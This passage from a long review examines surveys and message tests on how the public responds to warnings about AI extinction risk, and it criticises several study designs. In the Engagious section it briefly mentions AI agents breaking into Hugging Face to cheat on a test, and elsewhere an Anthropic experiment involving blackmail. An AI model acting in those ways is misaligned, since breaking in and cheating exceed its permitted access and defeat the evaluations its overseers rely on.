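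Before the event, 93% of respondents agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

### What the likelihood ratio means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for an upward shift. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same data would be under two hypotheses. Here both hypotheses concern only the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 upwards and 6 downwards.

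Suppose each of these people had a probability *q* of moving up. The probability of the observed answers is *q*²⁹ × (1 − *q*)⁶. If up and down were equally likely, *q* would be 1/2 and this probability would be (1/2)³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion. The value of *q* that fits the data best is the share who moved up, 29/35, which gives (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, or about 1 in 9.2 million. The second probability is 3,734 times the first.

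So the data would be 3,734 times as probable if people who changed had an 83% chance of moving up as they would be if the chance were 50%. This is strong evidence that the upward moves outnumbered the downward ones for some reason other than luck. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Kestin and Soares picked 83%, the value that fits best, after seeing the data. Averaging over every value of *q* from 0 to 1, with all treated as equally plausible beforehand, corrects for this. The ratio then falls to about 588:1, which is still strong evidence.

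Neither figure gives the odds that the talk persuaded people. The calculation leaves out the 54 who didn't change their answers, so the ratio would be the same if the 35 who did had come from an audience of 35,000. A move of one range also counts as much as a move of five. The reasons for the changes don't affect the result either. If all 29 who raised their answers had done so out of politeness to Soares, the ratio would still be 3,734:1.

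### Weaknesses of the design

The audience had chosen to come, and Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the event under the book's full title, which includes "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". People who found that claim absurd probably did not attend. The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered the 2023 version of the question, although the added assumption about unimpeded companies and the two years between the surveys explain some of the gap. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the global priority statement, compared with 93% of this audience. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a random group of students, let alone citizens, would react.

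Missing answers are less of a worry. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. But for more people to have lowered their estimates than raised them overall, at least 24 of those 40 would have to have lowered theirs, with none raising them. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched across both surveys, only 6 lowered their estimates.

The lack of a control group is more serious. Kestin and Soares could have asked some people the same questions an hour apart without the talk, or after a talk on something else. People sometimes change their answers when someone repeats a question, and raising the subject of extinction may itself make it seem more likely. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos about AI. The average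 estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting down AI development, had the largest effect, but estimates still rose by about 8 points after a Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns over AI. This study had no control group either. The estimates of Soares's audience changed about as much after an hour with him as these people's did after a single article or video, though his audience had started out unusually worried and had already heard much of what he said.

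Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure might explain part of the rise. Everyone in the hall knew which answer the speaker hoped for. Anonymity reduces the pressure but can't remove it, since people also like to feel they have learned something.

Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the study with the moderator, so nobody independent of the event analysed the surveys. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the published paper discloses most of its weaknesses, but people with less at stake might have chosen a stricter test.

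Nobody contacted the audience again to check whether the change in their views lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers had people talk with a chatbot that tried to change their view on a British political issue, and compared them with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. If the effect on Soares's audience faded at the same rate, the average rise of 6.4 points would have shrunk to about 2.5 after a month. The effect of a book talk may last longer than that of a chatbot conversation, especially if people take the book home.

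Finally, Kestin and Soares didn't ask attendees whether they thought a halt would work or whether they intended to help bring one about, so attendees may have left either determined or resigned. Stanford researchers have studied public views of AI using balanced briefings and control groups, which addresses some of the other problems.

### When people read the counterarguments

AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, had earlier tested written arguments on people who had not sought them out. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes four online polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

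In the first round, with 40 people, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve did not change them. By the calculation used for the Harvard study, this split gives a likelihood ratio of about 39:1, this time in favor of a downward shift. Many of those who lowered their estimates had also called the argument fairly compelling, which puzzled Grace and Young.

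Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. In the main round of 500 people, 20% moved up, 15% moved down and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by only about 1.3%. The same calculation gives a ratio of roughly 6:1, far weaker than at Harvard despite the much larger sample, because many people moved in each direction. They think the counterarguments explain the reversal. They are probably right, but they compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to read counterarguments or not, and 40 people is a small group.

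Grace and Young's other results are a good reason to want control groups. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which they introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but which only argued that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third for being compelling, though third from last at raising estimates. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Grace and Young admit that much of this is hard to distinguish from noise.

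The argument from expert opinion, which people who warn about AI use constantly, did worst at raising estimates. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while the participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A reader of the post plausibly suggested that many participants may have moved towards the experts' lower number. If so, Hubinger's "more than 10%" could reassure some people who hear it. The most effective arguments were about human processes that get out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change, rather than about AI as a rival species.

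The answer format also affected the estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't find the same position again. People who chose from ranges gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because the options included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made small numbers seem reasonable. The Harvard form had only one option below 5%, and its middle option, 40–60%, contained the median answer before the talk. Some of that audience may have chosen the middle option because they had no idea how to answer.

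Counterarguments lowered estimates in Grace and Young's study, but the Harvard audience heard objections for half an hour and its estimates still rose. This may be because Soares answered the objections, while Grace and Young's participants read them without a reply. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that a message that raises the other side's arguments and refutes them persuades better than one that ignores them, while a message that only mentions them persuades worse. The same reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument in future surveys, which would test this explanation directly. However, the differences between kinds of message are usually small, and the Harvard audience differed from the online one in many other ways.

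A debate is a harder test than a talk because opponents can answer back. In June 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued before a Canadian audience that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each gave a six-minute opening before a discussion among all four. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing to the sceptics. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that agreement fell from 67% to 64%, although 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds. The voting system failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. The 3-point fall may therefore mean nothing, but there was no rise like the one at Harvard, and the sceptics' presence on stage is an obvious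 possible reason.

### When AI experts read the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how specialists respond to written arguments. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people who worked on machine learning or had published on it, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale before and after a short reading.

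Field's survey software randomly gave each person one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI, served as the control that the Harvard study lacked.

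Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to rule out chance, and people responded much the same whichever text they had read. He thinks experts see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and that these worldviews are too stable for a brief text to change. This may be true, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups this small and answers this varied, comparing two groups' average ratings after the reading could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but still weak with 22 people.

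The ten at Harvard who never moved up said they were experts on the arguments about existential risk, whereas Field's participants were experts on machine learning. Of Field's participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. If the Harvard pattern had held, people so new to the arguments should have been easy to move.

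Field suspects that much of the scepticism among AI experts comes from not knowing the safety literature, since those who knew it least were also the least worried. But the link was weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. The causation could also run the other way, because researchers who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. Some participants also had specific objections to the text they read, for instance that its author simply extended a line on a graph, and more reading of the same kind would not answer those objections.

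## Message tests on which AI risks move people

The surveys by Kestin and Soares and by Grace and Young measured whether people came to think AI more dangerous. Campaigners also need people to act, and someone who raises their estimate of the risk of extinction by 20 points may still never write to their representative. Two organisations have tested which arguments for stricter AI rules might get people to act, or at least to support the rules. In late 2025 the Seismic Foundation and its partners advised campaigners not to build a public movement on extinction. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious found a way to make catastrophe sound plausible to people like those who had dismissed it a few weeks earlier.

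The advice against extinction messages comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Seismic worked on the report with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The group takes extinction seriously and wants rules that would help prevent it, but it thinks AI ranks too low among the public's concerns. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters don't care much about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide it without them.

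### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid messages about extinction partly to avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminders and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch people's attention and then lose it.

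They also think that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old chessboard story, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The first half of the board takes about 4 billion grains, which a rich ruler could manage, but the whole board takes about 18 quintillion. AI progress could speed up in a similar way if AI helps to build better AI. People who underestimate such growth will find a scenario that goes from today's chatbots to superintelligence in a few years absurd, even if they can follow each step.

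Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture one, but they also make it seem fictional.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred all three barriers from research on other subjects and have no experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Their search data fit poorly with the idea that people avoid thinking about death. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the well-publicised expert warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

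Trippenbach and colleagues take the searches as a sign that people respond to harm they can imagine in their own family. But the story that so many people looked up was also about death. The YouTuber Drew Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. People may avoid thinking about their own deaths but be fascinated by other people's. If so, extinction would be too personal a subject, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it isn't personal enough.

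The other two barriers have problems too. Some of the machine learning experts in Field's study doubted that growth would continue, which is different from failing to picture it. On personal reference, a Clearer Thinking survey found that 43% of participants worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves. People can evidently be concerned about something they don't expect to affect them much, though they may be slower to act on it.

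*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, seems not to fit the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public, yet nuclear war is also deadly and far from daily life. They answer in a footnote that nuclear war wasn't remote in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War.

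This is a reasonable answer, although Americans under 40 had no memory of the war and few American civilians had ever seen an air raid. But if it is right, avoidance of death is not much of a barrier by itself, because people could face a film about mass death when they knew of something like it. The AI warnings of 2025 lacked a precedent of that kind.

### The test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages online with 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give every message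 top marks. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored well, and about equally, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last.

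A MaxDiff score only compares messages with one another. If a message gains a point whenever someone picks it as best and loses one whenever someone picks it as worst, the points for all 18 messages must add up to zero. Some theme would have come last even if every message had moved respondents to contact their legislators. The result therefore shows only that people found other messages more compelling than those about extinction. It can't show that extinction messages "fail to mobilize" people, which is what Trippenbach and colleagues conclude.

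Three sentences are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one sentence, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero. A better sentence about extinction might likewise have changed that theme's rank. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill enormous numbers of people, scored higher than inequality and mental health, so respondents didn't simply reject messages about catastrophe.

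The results also depend on which themes are tested. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental harm, which did best in a British trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes the trial. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. (These are relative scores, not percentages of people who would act.) The trial is better evidence than Seismic's against leading with extinction, because each person read about a harm before answering, while Seismic's participants compared slogans. But jobs look much less promising in this trial.

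In Seismic's own focus groups, too, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can be compelling and still lead people to retrain rather than protest.

It would be better to observe what people do. More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment that went further. Climate researchers worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to vary Facebook advertisements for local events and see which ones drew people in. The advertisements reached more than 350,000 users in three British cities.

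In a pilot by Noah Wilson, however, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and afterwards 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Social pressure may explain part of this, as at Harvard, and participants may not act on their support. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that most people can't engage with the subject at all.

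### The audiences Seismic would target

Seismic also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. In its five-country survey, respondents placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 questions. Analysts combined related answers into a few broader scales and used a clustering algorithm to sort respondents into 20 segments. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these segments.

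"Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI enthusiastically and often protest. They fear for their jobs, which are mostly mid-level office work, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and mistrust AI developers, and 60% think there is too little regulation.

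World Guardians don't feel that their own jobs are very vulnerable. They worry about future generations, climate change and AI's part in war, so they fit poorly with the theory that people need a personal stake. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report how either segment ranked the 18 messages, so their claim that both are receptive to everyday themes is based on the worries people expressed in the earlier survey.

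### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. Researchers average each group's readings from moment to moment, so they can see which sentence lowers ratings among conservative men, for example. A discussion afterwards helps explain why. *UK Compass*, a British report, combined similar real-time testing of five AI policy messages with a survey of 2,774 adults.

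Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Each round tested separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script that worked began with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy. It then presented the Hugging Face break-in as an emerging problem, before turning to future dangers, which ranged from people using AI to cause catastrophe or control others, to AI threatening humans by itself.

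The script ended with six specific measures:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- Companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In July, the script asked participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. As details of the Hugging Face break-in emerged, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what the AI had done. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings about future dangers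 no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

Conservatives then accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that government could enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

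### Did a real incident change the conditions?

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Engagious's script also starts with jobs and children, and its July round failed much as Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted. A theme that does worse than others when each is tested as a single sentence can still convince people as part of a longer argument. The August result also fits the footnote on *The Day After*, because campaigners now had a precedent, though a far milder one than Hiroshima.

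Most participants learned of the break-in from the script, so it can't have changed their minds beforehand, but it had changed what a campaigner could truthfully tell them. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues that an alarming event achieves little unless people already believe that such an event would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly and see an obvious next step. He found that policymakers who heard about Anthropic's Mythos model worried about cyberattacks and went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype. Engagious's participants had no such preparation, but the script explained why the break-in mattered and offered six next steps.

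It is less certain that the story caused the improvement. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have made sceptics more receptive. The firm could have separated these effects by playing different versions to randomly chosen groups in the same week.

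Engagious published no group sizes or dial scores. If each group had about ten members, as focus groups often do, each round included about 20 conservatives. Chance alone could then make the share who found the danger plausible differ by some 30 percentage points between rounds. The change may well have been larger than that, but nobody can tell from the published memo.

A horrified listener might conclude too much from the break-in. The fact that agents broke into another company to cheat on a test is good evidence that developers can lose control of AI systems, but much weaker evidence that a later system would kill everyone.

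The organisations that ran these tests have reasons to like their results. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* page describes a business that refines advocacy messages for clients, and the memo doesn't say who paid for this work. The firm itself judged that the "techno-optimistic" script it tested as the opposition contained many weak arguments, and an AI company's publicists would probably have written a better one. Seismic wants to mobilise the public. Even *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by a communications practitioner who admires Seismic's research, describes its paper as a single report arguing for one strategy. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, shows that it designed its trial to produce evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately. None of this makes the findings false, but independent researchers should repeat the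 tests.

### The dispute over candour

Even if everyday harms mobilise people best, campaigners disagree about whether they should lead with them when their own greatest fear is extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms can lead to policies that also reduce catastrophic risks. Anger over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly credits climate campaigners with linking traffic pollution to long-term risk. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that politicians might set age limits for chatbots and do nothing more.

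Leading with everyday harms can also bring in people who reject the case for extinction risk. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* commented that he thought the risk was massively overblown and would never join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms that are already visible.

Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, objects that people notice when advocates argue for a concern they consider secondary, and then stop trusting them. He adds that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from those concerns to extinction. He also thinks it is unnecessary to avoid the subject. He recalls a dinner where guests worried about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of superintelligence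 wiping everyone out.

Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by his institute, MIRI, Soares writes that a friend who helped to draft the bill thought a milder version might have survived. Soares thinks the bill's mildness hurt it, because asking for annual reports looked "fishy" if its supporters really feared that everyone would die. He admits that he and his friend each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

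The campaign group ControlAI has stronger evidence for bluntness. It tells legislators about extinction "without mincing words", and more than 110 British lawmakers joined its campaign in about a year. But a lawmaker in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while most citizens will see a headline or a short video. ControlAI and Seismic could both be right if bluntness works in private meetings but not in headlines.

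If the people most afraid of an AI risk don't mention it, officials can hardly address it, and campaigns could well win the wrong rules. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the latest G7 meeting, and the ministers' declaration did not include loss of control. The same post describes a joint submission by about ten organisations that named no specific risk, although most of them had signed a call for "red lines" on AI.

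How much this matters depends on the campaign's goal. Engagious found that participants supported its six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for testing and incident reports may not need to mention extinction to succeed. But a worldwide halt to superintelligence would require sacrifices that hardly anyone would accept just to make chatbots safer.

Campaigns can also claim public support for measures that citizens never agreed to. Suppose a father signs a petition for safer chatbots, and the organisers cite his signature as evidence of public demand for a power to shut down AI training. He might have supported that too, but nobody asked him. A legislator who relied on such signatures would have a weak claim to a public mandate for that power, even if it turned out to be necessary.

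People who do talk about extinction should be candid too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Soares is sincere when he says everyone would die, but a citizen who hears only him will not learn how much many of his colleagues disagree.

Much of the dispute is about what campaigners leave out, but they can start with one subject and still mention another. Engagious's script opened with jobs and still told people that AI might threaten humanity on its own. Mentioning extinction also doesn't seem to distract the public from everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to the problems AI is already causing.

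## People who expect catastrophe but do not act

Some people already believe that AI might kill everyone, yet the belief barely affects their politics. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 American registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

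If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it but left AI off their list of top issues, then about 2% expected it and listed AI. So around 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of those who didn't expect it (4 out of 73). People who thought AI would probably end the human race were hardly more likely than other voters to name it as a top issue, and given the rounding, the two shares may well be equal.

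The headline says that these voters "don't care", but there are other possible explanations.

### Five explanations

Some of these voters may be fatalists. If they believe the outcome is settled, they have no reason to let it decide their vote, however frightening it is.

Others may have given a shallow answer. Axios observed in September that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of those who build it fear it could destroy humanity. Someone who mostly uses a chatbot to plan dinners may answer "likely" because she has heard that experts are worried, and then forget about it. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll together, lean towards a similar view, that the danger stays theoretical until people feel AI's effects in their own lives. Their evidence is that in most industries voters oppose a ban on automation, but not in software engineering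 and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make the issue matter to voters.

Extinction may also seem far off. A voter who expects it in 2150 has little reason to put it ahead of this year's rent. Another may expect it fairly soon but still name more pressing problems, especially when a pollster lets her choose only two. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* jokes that AI will have to "get in line" behind nuclear weapons, floods and heat waves.

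Finally, people may distrust the institutions that would have to act. A voter who thinks Congress would botch any AI law has no reason to choose candidates by what they say about AI. Distrust of the warnings themselves explains less of the inaction, because people who distrust them would mostly tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely, and so would not be among the quarter whose answers need explaining. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* describes this kind of distrust. Its columnist hid under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then heard about nuclear winter and climate change, and so was slow to believe the latest alarm.

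A pollster could begin to separate these explanations by asking the people who expect extinction a few more questions.

| Explanation | Question or test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Could any law or treaty change the odds? | "No" |
| Shallow answers | Ask for a percentage, and ask again a month later | Low percentages, or answers that jump about |
| Distant timing | When do you expect it? | After the respondent's lifetime |
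| More pressing problems | Rank ten issues instead of two | AI comes third or fourth |
| Distrust of institutions | Would the same law work if a body you trust enforced it? | "Yes", from people who otherwise say no |

Several of these explanations may be true of the same person. People may also say "nothing would work" to excuse not doing something they would never have done, so an experiment would be more convincing than the reasons they give. Researchers could tell a random half of these voters about a measure that many specialists think would reduce the danger, then ask all of them to rank the issues. If the informed half ranked AI higher, the belief that nothing would work was probably holding them back. If both halves ranked it the same, it would seem more likely that they had answered without much thought or that other problems were more pressing to them.

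### Wanting slow development and expecting fast

A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, offers some evidence on three of the explanations. The institute questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. Yet around half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards".

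Since 73% and 50% add up to 123%, at least 23% of the respondents wanted slow development and expected the opposite. They are not necessarily fatalists. Someone who expects a bill to fail because too few people will call their representatives may call hers for that reason. To identify fatalists, a pollster would have to ask whether public pressure could change what the companies do.

Distant timelines look like a weak explanation for this inaction. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. People could still expect disaster to follow much later, but most don't seem to think the technology itself is far off.

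There is also some evidence against a general distrust of institutions. When the institute asked who should decide the direction of advanced AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations most, with national government agencies a very close second. But this shows only a preference among the listed options, and people can prefer the government to a company without expecting much from either.

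The institute wants stricter rules, and it chose the questions. But in the September 2026 polls, large majorities also supported safety standards, and more people favoured slowing down than opposed it, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the institute's main result.

### Parents who are afraid

Interviews can show why people answer surveys as they do. Shammas (2026) interviewed parents for the CNN report *Parents confront a new fear* in the weeks after Coxon's post. One of them, Molly Kinder, had studied AI and jobs at the Brookings Institution. Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the report, describes how she stopped abruptly when she read the warnings a block from her four-year-old's school. She says she reacted first as a mother and then as an expert. She cleared her morning and wrote a long thread about her fear.

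Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, has a three-and-a-half-year-old son. She describes the danger as a constant low noise at the back of her mind and feels that a few companies are holding everybody hostage. She has decided not to let the "what ifs" overwhelm her and concentrates on her son, because she has to believe that her family has a future. A pollster might wrongly count her among the people who expect the worst and "don't care".

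A therapist from North Carolina, who asked CNN not to name her, went to Washington with the campaign group Pause AI US. She showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and asked what their bosses were doing about the threat. She ended every meeting in tears. She hopes that someone can stop AI, and she acted even though she worries that no one can or will.

Other parents cared about AI but not mainly about extinction. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, would rather deal with the harm that technology already does to children's education and mental health, and thinks this will protect later generations too. The interviews include only people willing to talk to a reporter about AI, so they can't show how common any of these reactions is. They do show that similar fear can lead one person to lobby Congress and another to focus on her child.

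### An experiment on AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tests whether political messages about AI can turn worry into action. The experiment concerns jobs, not extinction. The researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

About 3,300 of these people, chosen at random, read no message. Each of the others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Those who read a statement had to answer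 questions about it correctly before continuing. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements.

Of the people who had read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic statement lowered support for intervention by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3. The balanced statement raised support for intervention by 4 points even though it lowered willingness to sign by 3.5.

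Even fewer respondents acted when they received a link to the real petition at the end of the survey. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, but about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not match these signatures to what respondents had said they would do. A campaign that counts intentions may therefore overestimate its support many times over.

Battiston and colleagues also asked why parties haven't made AI a polarizing issue. The optimistic statement mainly affected pessimists and the pessimistic statement mainly affected optimists, so people moved towards the middle, whereas in most political disputes partisan messages drive people apart. Of those who signed a petition on the website, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. A party that took an extreme position would find few followers, and it would not know which voters to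 appeal to, because nobody can yet say who will win or lose from AI.

That plausibly explains the parties' silence, but it explains less well why willingness to sign fell. Uncertainty may have put people off, since the drop came mostly from respondents who had no clear view of AI beforehand. Every statement also ended with a politician's promise to act, and readers who believed the promise might well have concluded that somebody was already dealing with the problem. That would be complacency, which also discourages action but is nearly the opposite of fatalism.

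The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", overstates the result, because the pessimistic statement did not significantly reduce that potential. The effects were also short-lived. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies they wanted.

### The extended parallel process model

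For decades, health researchers have studied why some frightened people protect themselves and others don't. A common explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that Witte built the model from several older theories of fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by frightening people.

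According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message without considering what to do.

If a threat seems serious, a person becomes afraid and judges whether she can do anything about it. The model divides this judgement into response efficacy (whether the action would work) and self-efficacy (whether she can carry it out). A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that he can quit. With AI, people often doubt that the action would work, because anyone can ring a legislator but few people are sure that it helps.

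Her response depends on that second judgment. If she judges her efficacy to be high enough, she tries to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. If she judges it too low, she controls her fear instead, which leaves the danger unchanged. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: people stopped paying attention, turned on the person warning them, or forgot the threat and played it down.

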